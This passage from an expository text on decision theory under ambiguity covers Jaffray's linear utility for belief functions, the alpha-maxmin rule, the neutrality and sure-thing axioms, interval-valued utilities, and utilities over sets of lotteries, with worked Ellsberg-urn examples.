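- a lottery that gives w with probability alpha and b with probability 1 − alpha.

Then U(B) = alpha · u(w) + (1 − alpha) · u(b), where u is the agent's utility for single outcomes. Putting this into the sum gives Jaffray's formula:

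U(m) = the sum, over all sets B, of m(B) · [alpha · u(worst in B) + (1 − alpha) · u(best in B)].

Alpha may vary between pairs of worst and best outcomes, which is why Jaffray calls it a local index of pessimism. Dominance still limits how much it can vary. Let Low, Medium and High profits have utilities 0, 0.5 and 1, and suppose alpha is 0.2 for the pair Low and Medium. The set {Low, Medium} is then worth 0.8 · 0.5 = 0.4. Since {Low, High} must be worth at least as much, alpha for Low and High can be at most 0.6.

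With these illustrative utilities and a constant alpha, serving the customer in the television shop is worth

0.1 · 1 + 0.6 · [alpha · 0 + (1 − alpha) · 0.5] + 0.3 · [alpha · 0.5 + (1 − alpha) · 1],

which simplifies to 0.7 − 0.45 · alpha. This is 0.7 at alpha 0, 0.385 at alpha 0.7 and 0.25 at alpha 1. If the concert is worth 0.4, the retailer serves the customer when alpha is below 2/3 and goes to the concert when it is above. A retailer whose alpha is 0.8 for Low and Medium but 0.5 for Medium and High also values serving at 0.385, so a single valuation does not reveal whether alpha is constant.

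Denœux points out that, for any belief function, the values at alpha 1 and alpha 0 are also the lowest and highest expected utilities over the credal set. The distribution with the lowest expected utility gives each mass to the worst outcome in its set, which can be done for every set at once. With a constant alpha, Jaffray's formula is therefore the alpha-maxmin rule. An agent with alpha 0.7 values the bet on black at 2/3 · 0.3 = 0.2 and the bet on red at 1/3. It makes Ellsberg's choices and still has a linear utility over its belief states.

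### Other linear utilities for the same beliefs

Dropping the dominance axiom allows many other rules that are linear in the masses. Philippe Smets proposed dividing each mass equally among the members of its set and then maximising expected utility with the resulting probabilities, which he called pignistic. In the television shop this gives 0.475, the same as alpha 1/2, because no set has more than two members. On larger sets the two rules differ. If utility is money, the pignistic value of {$0, $1, $1,000} is about 334 and that of {$0, $999, $1,000} is about 666, so an agent using the rule strictly prefers f₂ in the table above to f₁, even though f₁ is at least as good in every state. The agent also values the bets on red and on black equally, at 1/3, so the rule cannot reproduce Ellsberg's pattern.

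Hendon and colleagues keep the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms but replace Jaffray's dominance axiom with a consistency requirement. A single lottery, with a positive probability for every outcome, must exist such that each set of outcomes is as good as that lottery conditional on the set. The agent then divides the mass on each set among its outcomes in fixed proportions. If losing gets four times the weight of winning, the bet on black is worth 2/3 · 1/5, or about 0.13, and the agent prefers red. Intermediate outcomes now affect a set's value, so this rule generally conflicts with Jaffray's axiom. A linear utility alone does not determine the value of a set of outcomes, and the choice between these extra axioms depends on how the agent ought to treat ignorance.

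### The neutrality axiom and complete ignorance

Treating belief functions over outcomes as the objects of choice already assumes that the agent is indifferent between any two acts that generate the same belief function over outcomes. Jaffray and Wakker call this assumption about ignorance the neutrality axiom. It seems right for the bets on black and on yellow from Ellsberg's urn, but it is harder to accept in other cases.

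The justification divides the agent's uncertainty into two stages. In the television shop, the retailer knows the probability of each type of set that the customer might already own. Each type narrows down what the customer might buy, but the retailer is completely ignorant about which option within that range the customer will choose. An event is then certain if it includes the whole range, impossible if it includes none of it, and undetermined otherwise. No undetermined event is more likely than another, even if it contains more possibilities. The belief in an event is the probability that the first stage makes it certain.

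Wakker (2000), in *Dempster Belief Functions Are Based on the Principle of Complete Ignorance*, states the corresponding principle of choice. If the agent knows only that the truth lies in a set F, two acts are equivalent whenever they have the same possible outcomes on F. The neutrality axiom combines this principle with the usual assumption for lotteries that only the probabilities of outcomes matter, not which events produce them. Wakker considers this assumption relatively uncontroversial, so whether decisions should be based on belief functions of this kind depends on whether the principle of complete ignorance is reasonable.

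The main argument for the principle is that it requires no subjective input and does not depend on how finely someone describes the possibilities. Denœux gives the example of an investor who knows nothing about which of three economic scenarios will occur and weights them equally. One stock has payoffs of 49, 70 and 2, an average of 40.3, and another has payoffs of 22, 76 and 25, an average of 41, so the investor buys the second. If the investor splits the first scenario in two, according to whether there is life on Mars, and weights the four scenarios equally, the averages become 42.5 and 36.25, and the investor buys the first stock instead. The investor would switch back on learning that Mars is lifeless. A rule that depends only on the set of possible payoffs gives the same answer before and after the split.

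### Why the full sure-thing principle must fail

The drawback of this invariance appears with only three states. We can restate Jaffray and Wakker's proof using an urn whose balls are red, black or yellow in completely unknown proportions. Unlike in Ellsberg's urn, the number of red balls is also unknown, so all the mass is on {red, black, yellow}.

| Bet on | If red | If black | If yellow | Possible outcomes |
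|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 or 1 |
| red or black | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 or 1 |
| red or yellow | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 or 1 |
| any colour | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The bets on red and on red-or-black generate the same belief function, so by neutrality the agent is indifferent between them. Both pay 0 on yellow. Changing this payment to 1 turns them into bets on red-or-yellow and on any colour. The sure-thing principle requires the agent to remain indifferent, so a bet known only to pay 0 or 1 must be as good as a certain 1.

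We can also change the original two bets' payoff on red from 1 to 0, which turns them into a certain loss and a bet on black. By the same principle, an outcome of 0 or 1 is then as good as a certain 0. Together, these indifferences imply that a certain win is no better than a certain loss. Any agent that prefers winning to losing must therefore violate either neutrality or the sure-thing principle. Under Jaffray's formula with alpha 0.7, the agent values the first three bets in the table at 0.3 each and the last at 1, so it violates the sure-thing principle.

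More troublingly, the agent in the example is indifferent between the bet on red and the bet on red-or-black, even though the second is at least as good whatever the colour and better if the ball is black. Wakker calls this the most critical property of the principle of complete ignorance. Jaffray and Wakker accept it as a drawback that comes with complete objectivity. They stress that the agent never strictly prefers a dominated act, and that a Bayesian is also indifferent between acts that differ only in states with probability 0.

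The comparison with Bayesians is not exact, though, because a state with probability 0 makes no difference to any bet, while here adding black to the bet on red-or-yellow makes it a certain win. A better defence is that the indifference requires very severe ignorance. If even 0.01 of mass moves from {red, black, yellow} to {black}, the agent strictly prefers the bet on red-or-black to the bet on red.

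Baccelli and Hartmann (2023), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, note that the general maxmin rule also satisfies weak dominance, under which an act at least as good in every state is at least as good overall, but need not satisfy the strict version. Michèle Cohen and Jaffray studied the opposite solution in 1980. Their agent strictly prefers red-or-black to red, but is indifferent between each of them and a bet on yellow. Its indifference is therefore not transitive, so no numerical utility can represent its ranking. Someone who wants a linear utility gives up less with Jaffray and Wakker's solution.

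### The sure-thing principle for unambiguous events

The sure-thing principle still holds in part. An event is unambiguous if every set that carries mass lies wholly inside or wholly outside it. Its belief and plausibility are then equal, so it has an ordinary probability. In Ellsberg's urn, red and black-or-yellow are both unambiguous. Black is ambiguous because the set {black, yellow} carries mass and lies only partly inside it.

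Jaffray and Wakker's weak sure-thing principle applies only to these events. If two acts have the same outcomes outside an unambiguous event, replacing those shared outcomes with any other shared outcomes does not change the agent's preference between the acts. Ellsberg's choices are consistent with the principle. The bets on red and on black have the same outcome on yellow and differ on red-or-black, but red-or-black is ambiguous, so the principle does not apply.

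Where it does apply, Jaffray's formula satisfies it. At alpha 0.7, a bet on black is worth 0.2, and an act that pays 0.25 if the ball is black or yellow is worth 2/3 · 0.25, or about 0.167. Both pay 0 on red. If both pay 1 on red instead, the value of each rises by exactly 1/3, so the agent still prefers the act that includes the bet on black.

Jaffray and Wakker prove that this connection holds in general. They assume that the ranking is complete and transitive and satisfies neutrality. Under Herstein and Milnor's continuity axiom, which they call mixture-continuity, the ranking has a utility linear in the masses if and only if it satisfies the weak sure-thing principle.

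To derive linearity from the weak principle, let f, g and h be any belief functions over outcomes, and consider two acts that depend on a fair coin. On heads, one act generates f and the other generates g. On tails, both generate h. Overall, the acts generate the mixtures ½f + ½h and ½g + ½h. Heads is an unambiguous event, so by the weak principle, the agent's preference between these mixtures stays the same if we replace h in both with any other belief function.

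Suppose the agent strictly prefers ½f + ½h to ½g + ½h. Replacing h by f shows that it prefers f to ½f + ½g, and replacing h by g shows that it prefers ½f + ½g to g. By transitivity, it prefers f to g. So if the agent is indifferent between f and g, it cannot strictly prefer either mixture with h and must be indifferent between them. This is independence for indifferent objects and half-and-half mixtures, the only form of independence that Herstein and Milnor's theorem needs. Together with continuity, it yields a linear utility.

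For the other direction, let A be an unambiguous event with probability p, and let two acts generate f and g on A and the same belief function h outside it. Because no set with positive mass overlaps both A and its complement, the acts as a whole generate pf + (1 − p)h and pg + (1 − p)h. Their utilities are pU(f) + (1 − p)U(h) and pU(g) + (1 − p)U(h). The second term is the same in both, so h does not affect which utility is higher.

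The theorem replaces a condition on abstract mixtures with one on acts, which are easier to judge. Unlike Savage's theorem, it takes the agent's belief function as given. Denœux reports that Zhou and colleagues have since derived both the utility and a unique belief function from preferences alone, using axioms that are quite technical and hard to interpret. He considers their result the closest counterpart so far to Savage's.

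### Denœux and Shenoy's interval-valued utility

Denœux and Shenoy object that Jaffray's axioms use the wrong operation. In Dempster and Shafer's theory, an agent combines independent pieces of evidence by Dempster's rule. The agent multiplies the masses of every pair of sets, one from each piece of evidence, and assigns each product to the set of possibilities the two sets share. The agent then discards the products of pairs that share no possibilities and rescales the rest to sum to 1. Suppose one piece of evidence about the television puts 0.6 on {Low, Medium} and 0.4 on all three ranges, and another puts 0.5 on {Medium, High} and 0.5 on all three. Dempster's rule puts 0.3 on {Medium}, the only range in both {Low, Medium} and {Medium, High}, whereas averaging the masses puts nothing on {Medium} alone.

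Jaffray interprets belief as the lowest probability in a credal set. Denœux and Shenoy regard this interpretation as incompatible with Dempster's rule, so they find it unclear whether Jaffray's theorem applies to belief functions as Dempster and Shafer understood them. Their own axioms adapt Luce and Raiffa's version of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theory, but use Dempster's rule to reduce a two-stage gamble to a single stage.

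One of their examples begins with an urn of 30 black balls and 60 that are red or yellow in unknown proportion. If the agent draws black or red, it gets a bet on drawing red from Ellsberg's urn, and if it draws yellow, the bet is on drawing black from Ellsberg's urn. Dempster's rule gives the whole gamble a mass of 3/27 on {win}, 10/27 on {lose} and 14/27 on {win, lose}. The plausibility of winning is thus 17/27, or about 0.63.

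A calculation with credal sets that treats the two draws as independent gives a highest winning chance of only 15/27, or about 0.56. This is lower because the composition of the first urn is fixed before the second draw, whereas Dempster's rule also counts as possible wins the cases where the unknown colour in the first urn happens to select whichever bet will win.

This difference arises only when the first stage is ambiguous. If a coin with known odds selects the bet, Dempster's rule also averages the masses, and independence requires only this averaging. Denœux and Shenoy recover Jaffray's formula as a special case of their theorem. They object to his justification of it, but someone who rejects Jaffray's reading of belief can still use the formula.

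Their more substantial change is to the continuity axiom. In Jaffray's theory, knowing only that the outcome lies in some set is exactly as good as some lottery between the best and worst outcomes overall. Denœux and Shenoy doubt that an agent can always find such a lottery. They describe an agent that knows only that it will get $0 or $100. It prefers this prospect to a lottery with at most a 0.2 chance of $100, but prefers the lottery if the chance is at least 0.3. If the chance is between 0.2 and 0.3, it cannot say which it prefers. Its utility for the set {$0, $100} is then the interval from 0.2 to 0.3.

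The agent values a belief function by averaging the intervals for its sets, weighted by their masses, so both ends of the resulting interval are linear utilities. It ranks one option at least as high as another only if both ends are at least as high. When one interval lies strictly inside the other, the options are incomparable, so the ranking is incomplete. On Ellsberg's urn, this agent's utilities are:

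| Bet on | Lower utility | Upper utility |
|---|---|---|
| red | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| black | 0.133 | 0.2 |
| red or yellow | 0.467 | 0.533 |
| black or yellow | 0.667 | 0.667 |

It makes both of Ellsberg's choices, and so does any agent whose upper utility for {$0, $100} is below 1/2. If the interval for that set were 0.4 to 0.6 instead, the utility of the bet on black would range from 0.267 to 0.4. The bet on red has a utility of 0.333, which falls inside that range, so the agent could not rank the two bets.

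The agent's preference can also change with the number of balls in the urn. Suppose an urn contains exactly one red ball and the others may be any of five other colours, including blue. With n balls, a bet on red is worth 1/n, and a bet on blue is worth (n − 1)/n times the interval from 0.2 to 0.3. With four balls, red is worth 0.25 and blue 0.15 to 0.225, so the agent prefers red. With five balls, red is worth 0.2 and blue 0.16 to 0.24, so the agent prefers neither. With eight balls, red is worth 0.125 and blue 0.175 to 0.263, so the agent prefers blue.

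Intervals require more information from the agent. With four possible outcomes, the general version of the theory needs 24 numbers. Adding Jaffray's dominance axiom reduces this to 14, and using the same two degrees of pessimism for every set reduces it to 4, compared with 3 for Jaffray's formula with a constant alpha. To find the interval for a set, Denœux and Shenoy suggest offering the agent a lottery between the best and worst outcomes. Raising the chance of the best outcome from 0 until the agent no longer prefers the set gives the lower end of the interval. Lowering it from 1 until the agent no longer prefers the lottery gives the upper end. If the two ends are equal for every set, the agent has a complete ranking and Jaffray's utility represents it.

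## Building a linear utility when beliefs are sets of probabilities

Many credal sets do not come from masses. In a version of an example by Mark Machina, an agent draws a ball from an urn holding black and white balls in unknown proportions. A white ball wins a Medium prize. After a black ball, a fair coin toss determines whether the prize is High or Low. The agent knows that Low and High are equally likely, but the chance of each could be anything from 0 to 1/2. A belief function with mass 1/2 on {Low, Medium} and 1/2 on {Medium, High} gives the right range of probabilities for each prize. However, it also allows Low and Medium to have probability 1/2 each and High to have probability 0, which is impossible with a fair coin.

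To cover such cases, Dumav and Stinchcombe take the objects of choice to be closed convex sets of lotteries, which contain their boundaries and every weighted average of their members. They combine these sets by set mixing, because statewise mixing would require the acts that produced them. The ranking of sets is complete, transitive and continuous, and it satisfies independence for set mixtures. Continuity means that a small enough change to two sets never reverses a strict preference between them. Herstein and Milnor's theorem then guarantees that a linear utility exists but does not give a formula for it.

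### Two outcomes

When the only outcomes are winning and losing, a lottery is a chance of winning, and a convex set of lotteries is an interval [a, b]. Every such interval is a mixture of three belief states: a sure win with weight a, complete ignorance [0, 1] with weight b − a, and a sure loss with weight 1 − b. The lowest chance of winning in this mixture is a, and the highest is a + (b − a) = b. For instance, the bet on black from Ellsberg's urn is a mixture of complete ignorance with weight 2/3 and a sure loss with weight 1/3.

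Let a sure win have utility 1 and a sure loss utility 0, and write 1 − alpha for the utility of complete ignorance. Linearity then gives

U([a, b]) = a + (b − a) · (1 − alpha) = alpha · a + (1 − alpha) · b.

One interval dominates another if both of its ends are at least as high. Complete ignorance dominates a sure loss, and a sure win dominates complete ignorance, so the utility of complete ignorance, 1 − alpha, must lie between 0 and 1. Without dominance, alpha could be 1.2, and the agent would prefer a certain loss to a bet it knew nothing about. So with two outcomes, every linear utility that respects dominance is an alpha-maxmin rule. The three weights are also masses on {win}, {win, lose} and {lose}, so Jaffray's theory already covers this case.

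This utility equals the midpoint minus (2 · alpha − 1) times the half-width, so it penalises half-width at the same rate for every bet. If an agent finds complete ignorance as good as a known 0.3 chance, its rate is 0.4, and we can predict that it values the bet on black at 1/3 − 0.4 · 1/3 = 0.2.

Dumav and Stinchcombe also describe agents whose penalty for ambiguity grows with the cube of the interval's width. Suppose an agent values [a, b] at its midpoint minus 0.15 · (b − a)³, so complete ignorance is as good as a known chance of 0.35. Mixing each with a sure loss of weight 1/3 turns complete ignorance into the bet on black and the known chance into about 0.233. Independence requires the agent to be indifferent between the two, but it values the bet on black at 0.289. The agent hardly minds slight ambiguity and minds a lot of ambiguity much more. This seems a sensible attitude, but no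 linear utility can express it.

### Sets that are not convex

Suppose the agent learns that the 60 unknown balls in Ellsberg's urn are either all black or all yellow. A bet on black then wins with chance 0 or 2/3. Mixing the set {0, 2/3} half and half with itself gives {0, 1/3, 2/3}, because set mixing pairs every member with every member. If the utility is linear, this mixture has the same utility as the original set. Averaging four copies adds 1/6 and 1/2, and the utility is still the same. As the number of copies grows, the chances fill the interval [0, 2/3] ever more densely. By continuity, the original set has the same utility as the whole interval.

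The same argument works with any number of outcomes. Under a linear utility, a set is exactly as good as its convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it. The agent therefore doesn't care whether the urn's composition is all-or-nothing or could be anything in between. Dumav and Stinchcombe note that agents with non-linear utilities may strictly prefer the hull.

Non-convex sets also break one of the rules for a mixture space. If we mix A with B and then mix the result with B, we may average two different members of B, and a non-convex B need not contain that average. Herstein and Milnor's theorem therefore applies only to the convex sets, but the agent's attitude to any other set follows from its attitude to that set's convex hull.

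### The general theorem

With three or more outcomes, different utility functions can disagree about which lottery in a set is worst. Dumav and Stinchcombe's theorem allows for any number of them. Scale every utility function on outcomes so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1. Then every continuous linear utility over convex sets of lotteries has, up to scale and origin, the form

U(A) = the sum of xᵢ · (lowest expected value of uᵢ over A) + the sum of yⱼ · (highest expected value of vⱼ over A),

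or is a limit of utilities of this form. The weights xᵢ and yⱼ are non-negative and together sum to 1. If infinitely many utility functions have weight, the sums become integrals.

The familiar rules are special cases:

- If A contains a single lottery, its lowest and highest expected values are equal. U is then ordinary expected utility, and the utility of each outcome is the weighted average of its values under all the functions.
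- If all the weight is on the minimum of one function, U is the maxmin rule.
- If the minimum of one function has weight alpha and the maximum of the same function has weight 1 − alpha, U is the alpha-maxmin rule.

Olszewski (2007), in *Preferences Over Sets of Lotteries*, derived the alpha-maxmin rule for this setting. In Olszewski's model, the agent chooses a set of lotteries, and Nature then picks which lottery from that set the agent gets. A larger set represents more ambiguous information, and alpha measures the agent's attitude to that ambiguity.

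The proof of the general theorem starts by representing each set as a function. For a convex set A and a scaled utility function u, let ψ(u) be the lowest expected value of u over A. This function ψ is called the support function of A. It determines A, because A consists of exactly those lotteries that give every u an expected value of at least ψ(u). Mixing two sets averages their support functions, since u can be minimised over each set separately. A linear utility over sets is therefore a linear function of their support functions.

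With finitely many outcomes, sums and differences of support functions can approximate any continuous function of u as closely as we like. If the utility changes at most in proportion to the change in a set, it extends to all of these continuous functions. By the Riesz representation theorem, the utility must then be a weighted sum (or integral) of the values ψ(u), with weights that may be positive or negative. A positive weight gives a minimum. A negative weight on the minimum of u is equivalent, up to a constant, to a positive weight on the maximum of 1 − u, because the maximum of 1 − u is 1 minus the minimum of u.

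With two outcomes there are only two scaled utility functions. One is 1 for winning and 0 for losing, and the other is the reverse. Their lowest expected values over [a, b] are a and 1 − b. Putting weight alpha on the first and −(1 − alpha) on the second gives

alpha · a − (1 − alpha)(1 − b) = alpha · a + (1 − alpha) · b − (1 − alpha),

which is the alpha-maxmin rule with a constant subtracted.

### More than one utility function

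The urn with the coin illustrates the effect of the extra utility functions. Suppose two utility functions both give Low 0 and High 1, but the first gives Medium 0.2 and the second gives it 0.8. The agent puts half its weight on the minimum of each.

| Utility function | All balls white (Medium for certain) | All balls black (coin toss) | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
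| second | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The ambiguous option is worth (0.2 + 0.5)/2 = 0.35. Medium for certain is worth (0.2 + 0.8)/2 = 0.5, and so is the coin toss, so every lottery in the set is worth 0.5 on its own. An agent that ranked single lotteries in the same way and followed expected utility, the maxmin rule or the alpha-maxmin rule would have to value the set at 0.5 too, so this agent follows none of the three rules. It dislikes not knowing how much risk it faces, even though the amount of risk doesn't change its expected utility.

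Dumav and Stinchcombe's own version spreads the weight evenly over every value for Medium between 0 and 1, and puts two thirds of it on minima and one third on maxima. This gives the set a utility of 11/24, again below 1/2.

Olszewski excludes such agents with a further axiom, set betweenness, as Gajdos, Hayashi and colleagues (2008) point out in *Attitude toward imprecise information*. Under this axiom, the union of two sets ranks between them. Here the two single lotteries are worth 0.5 each, but the set containing both is worth 0.35, which violates the axiom. This cannot happen with one utility function, because the union has the lower of the two minima and the higher of the two maxima.

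A second act uses the same urn and coin. Heads gives Medium whatever the ball's colour, while tails gives Low if the ball is black and High if it is white. If Medium has utility t, the expected utility of the first act lies between t and 1/2, and that of the second between t/2 and t/2 + 1/2. The two ranges have the same midpoint, but the second is at least as wide. The agent above values the second act at (0.1 + 0.4)/2 = 0.25 and prefers the first. Machina showed that a well-known family of rank-dependent rules, which weight outcomes by their rank, must be indifferent between these acts. Many linear utilities instead favour the first act, because its larger stakes depend on the known odds of the coin.

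Using one function for the minimum and another for the maximum also lets the agent's pessimism depend on which outcomes are possible. Suppose the minimum has weight 0.75 and its function assigns Medium 0.6, while the maximum has weight 0.25 and its function assigns Medium 0.2. Getting Medium for certain is then worth 0.75 · 0.6 + 0.25 · 0.2 = 0.5. If the agent knows only that it will get Low or Medium, the prospect is worth 0.25 · 0.2 = 0.05, and if it knows only that it will get Medium or High, the prospect is worth 0.75 · 0.6 + 0.25 · 1 = 0.7. In Jaffray's terms, alpha is 0.9 for the first pair and 0.6 for the second, so the agent minds ambiguity less when the outcomes are better.

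Dumav and Stinchcombe call this decreasing relative ambiguity aversion. They show that wealthier people who buy less insurance may be less averse to ambiguity rather than less averse to risk. An economist who ignores this possibility will overestimate how quickly risk aversion falls with wealth.

The drawback of this flexibility is that the agent likes some ambiguity. For example, suppose the agent values a lottery with a 0.6 chance of High and a 0.4 chance of Low at 0.6, and Medium for certain at 0.5. If it doesn't know which of the two it will get, the lowest value of the first function and the highest value of the second are both 0.6, so it values the prospect at 0.6, as much as the better of the two.

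### Ambiguity aversion on triangles

Even with a single utility function, it is not obvious which values of alpha make an agent ambiguity averse. Dumav and Stinchcombe define ambiguity aversion as a dislike of expanding a set around its centre. If a set is symmetric about a point, as line segments and ellipses are, the expected utility at that point is halfway between the lowest and the highest in the set. An alpha-maxmin agent is therefore ambiguity averse on such sets exactly when alpha is at least 1/2.

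A triangle has no point of symmetry, so Dumav and Stinchcombe use its Steiner point, which is the average of the corners weighted by how sharply the boundary turns at each one.

The urn with the coin gives a triangle if we add green balls, again in an unknown proportion. A green ball gives a lottery with a 0.2 chance of Low, 0.5 of Medium and 0.3 of High. With utilities of 0, 0.5 and 1, the white and black corners are each worth 0.5 and the green corner is worth 0.55. The triangle's angle at the green corner is about 167 degrees, so this corner has a weight of only 0.037 in the Steiner point, which is worth about 0.502.

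An agent with alpha 0.9 values the triangle at 0.9 · 0.5 + 0.1 · 0.55 = 0.505. This is more than the centre is worth, so by the definition the agent likes the ambiguity, despite being very pessimistic. On this triangle, only agents with alpha above about 0.963 dislike it. The threshold is closer to 1 for flatter triangles, and Dumav and Stinchcombe prove that no agent with alpha below 1 is ambiguity averse on all of them.

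The result depends heavily on the choice of centre. If we used the plain average of the corners instead, the centre would be worth 0.517 and the agent with alpha 0.9 would be ambiguity averse. So would any agent with alpha of at least 2/3, on every triangle. Dumav and Stinchcombe use the Steiner point because they want to split each linear utility into an attitude to risk and an attitude to ambiguity, which requires the centre of a mixture of sets to be the same mixture of their centres. The Steiner point is the only continuous centre that meets this requirement and moves with a set when we shift or rotate it. But it depends on the angles between lotteries, which have no clear meaning for someone choosing between them. It seems more natural to conclude that the Steiner point is a poor guide to caution than that an agent with alpha 0.9 is not cautious.

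### Ahn's theory

*Ambiguity without a state space* (Ahn 2008) also studies preferences over sets of lotteries but drops linearity. To value a set, the agent applies a function φ to the expected utility of each lottery in the set, then averages the results using a fixed weighting of lotteries. A concave φ makes the agent averse to ambiguity, and weights that favour bad lotteries can do so too.

Suppose φ is the square root and the agent weights all winning chances equally. For each bet, averaging the square roots of the possible winning chances and squaring the result gives the known chance of winning that is as good as the bet.

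| Belief state | Average square root | Equally good known chance |
|---|---|---|
| [0, 2/3] (black) | 0.544 | 0.296 |
| [1/3, 1] (red or yellow) | 0.808 | 0.652 |
| [0, 1] (complete ignorance) | 0.667 | 0.444 |

The agent makes both of Ellsberg's choices, since 0.296 is less than 1/3 and 0.652 is less than 2/3. But it violates independence. It is indifferent between complete ignorance and a known chance of 0.444. When we mix each with a sure win, giving the win a weight of 1/3, complete ignorance becomes [1/3, 1] and the known chance becomes 0.630. The agent now strictly prefers the ambiguous option, which it values at 0.652.

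With three outcomes, the averaging can let a tiny change in the agent's information nearly double the value of an option, even without a φ. Consider two triangles of lotteries that both have Low for certain and High for certain as corners. The third corner is a 0.99 chance of High and a 0.01 chance of Medium in the first triangle, and a 0.99 chance of Low and a 0.01 chance of Medium in the second. Both triangles almost coincide with the line from Low to High, so they represent almost the same information. If the agent weights lotteries equally, a triangle is worth the average of its corners, which is 0.665 for the first and 0.335 for the second.

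As the slivers get thinner, these values tend towards 2/3 and 1/3, so no value for the line itself would make the utility continuous. This is why Ahn's theory covers only single lotteries and sets with the full dimension of the space of lotteries. Gajdos and colleagues regard this restriction as a limitation, and it is a serious one here because it excludes the urn with the coin.

### Which belief states can acts produce?

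Sets of lotteries are a convenient domain for a theory, but agents usually choose between acts, and a given credal set may produce very few belief states. Ellsberg's urn allows eight bets with payoffs of 0 and 1, one for each combination of winning colours. These bets produce only six belief states: known chances of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and the intervals [0, 2/3] and [1/3, 1]. An almost neutral agent with alpha 0.51 ranks these in the same order as an extremely pessimistic one with alpha 0.99, so choices among the eight bets cannot distinguish the two agents.

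A richer set of states doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the state is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent's set of probabilities contains every distribution whose density is between 0.5 and 1.5 everywhere. If a bet wins when the number falls in some region, the range of its probability of winning depends only on the region's total length.

| Total length of the winning region | Lowest chance | Highest chance |
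|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

A longer region raises both ends of the interval, so dominance alone settles every comparison, and a maxmin agent always chooses the same bet as an agent that looks only at the best case. No bet has a known winning chance other than 0 or 1, so these agents can't be offered Ellsberg's choice between a known chance and an unknown one.

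A larger credal set can produce fewer belief states. If the credal set contains every distribution on the numbers from 0 to 1, a bet can produce only three belief states: a sure loss, a sure win and complete ignorance. A much smaller credal set can produce every interval of winning probabilities. Suppose a coin of unknown bias decides whether the number falls in the lower or upper half, and all numbers within each half are equally likely. A bet that wins on a fraction a of the lower half and a fraction b of the upper half then produces the interval [a, b]. With three outcomes instead of two, however, this credal set produces only single lotteries and line segments.

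Dumav and Stinchcombe call a credal set descriptively complete if, for every closed and bounded convex set of lotteries, some act produces exactly that set. In one example, the agent is uncertain about two numbers between 0 and 1. It knows nothing about the first, and the second is uniformly distributed whatever the first is. An act can produce any such set of lotteries by using the first number to select a lottery from the set and the second to determine that lottery's outcome.

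These two ingredients are also necessary. According to *The multiple priors of the open-minded decision maker* (2021), a credal set can produce every convex set of lotteries exactly when it can produce both a single uniform distribution over an interval and the set of all distributions over an interval. If it cannot produce both, there are sets of lotteries arbitrarily close to any given set that it cannot produce.

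Completeness also affects the form of the utility. In Paolo Ghirardato and colleagues' version of the alpha-maxmin rule, alpha may differ between acts, but it must be the same for two acts if the expected utility of one is a rescaled version of the other's across the whole credal set. If the credal set is descriptively complete, a pair of acts related in this way can produce any two ambiguous belief states. If the agent also cares only about belief states, alpha must therefore be the same for all ambiguous belief states. Alpha can vary only because most credal sets generate too few belief states to connect one act with another.

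### Making the information part of the option

In the model of Gajdos and colleagues, the agent ranks pairs (P, f), where f is an act and P is the set of distributions over states that the agent's information allows. This avoids reducing acts to belief states and lets the agent compare the same bet under different information. For example, it can compare betting on black from an urn whose contents it knows with betting on black from an urn whose contents it doesn't know.

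In the general version of the theory, the agent selects some of the distributions in P and applies the maxmin rule to them. Further axioms imply that it shrinks P towards its Steiner point by a fixed proportion. The value of the pair is then

ε · (lowest expected utility over P) + (1 − ε) · (expected utility at the Steiner point of P),

where ε lies between 0 and 1. Ellsberg had already suggested a formula like this in 1961. An agent with ε = 1 follows the maxmin rule, and one with ε = 0 maximises expected utility.

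One of the further axioms, independence for information, requires that for a fixed act, mixing two information sets with the same third set in the same proportion leaves their ranking unchanged. The formula satisfies this axiom because the lowest expected utility and the Steiner point of a mixture of sets are weighted averages of their values for the individual sets. So for each act the agent has a linear utility over sets of distributions on states.

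For Ellsberg's urn, P is a line segment, and its Steiner point is the midpoint, where each colour has probability 1/3. With ε = 0.4, a bet on black is worth 0.6 · 1/3 = 0.2 and a bet on red-or-yellow is worth 0.4 · 1/3 + 0.6 · 2/3 = 0.533. An alpha-maxmin agent with alpha = 0.7 assigns the same values. The two rules agree whenever P is a line segment and alpha = (1 + ε)/2.

The alpha-maxmin agent and the agent of Gajdos and colleagues disagree when they know nothing about an urn with more than two colours. Suppose one urn contains black and white balls and another contains black, white and green balls, both in completely unknown proportions. A bet on black has the same belief state for both urns, since its chance of winning could be anything from 0 to 1. The alpha-maxmin agent values both bets at 0.3. The agent of Gajdos and colleagues values the first at 0.6 · 1/2 = 0.3 and the second at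 0.6 · 1/3 = 0.2, so no utility over belief states, linear or otherwise, can represent its ranking.

If we require the agent to treat options with the same belief state as equally good, the theory reduces to the maxmin rule. In the three-colour urn, bets on black, on white, and on black-or-white would all need the same value k. Every selected distribution would have to give black and white a probability of at least k each, and so at least 2k together. But for black-or-white to be worth only k, some selected distribution must give the two together a probability of k. This is possible only if k = 0, as the maxmin rule implies. Gajdos and colleagues use a similar argument to show that the agent must select every distribution in P.

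They consider this a reason not to work with belief states alone. An agent that is neutral towards ambiguity and treats colours alike should value a bet on black at 1/2 with two colours and at 1/3 with three. Olszewski's rule gives these values only if alpha is 1/2 with two colours and 2/3 with three, so no single alpha gives both.

However, the preference for the unknown urn in Hill's ten-colour case counts against their view. If the agent treats the colours alike, the formula values a bet on that urn at (1 − ε)/10, which is never more than the 1/10 value of a bet on the known urn.

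The formula also makes values depend on how finely the agent describes the states, as equal weighting did for Denœux's investor. If the owner of the two-colour urn points out that some white balls may be scratched, the agent has three kinds of ball to distinguish. With ε = 0.4, the value of the bet on black falls from 0.3 to 0.2, although scratches don't affect whether the ball is black. A utility over belief states avoids this, but the agent must then accept the indifferences that follow from Jaffray and Wakker's neutrality axiom.

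## When the options are acts: weakening the independence axiom

An agent that ranks acts and mixes them statewise can take account of unknowns that its options share. But full independence for statewise mixtures rules out imprecise beliefs, so theorists of ambiguity have replaced it with weaker axioms. The weaker the axiom, the more rules for valuing acts it allows.

### Why full independence gives a single prior

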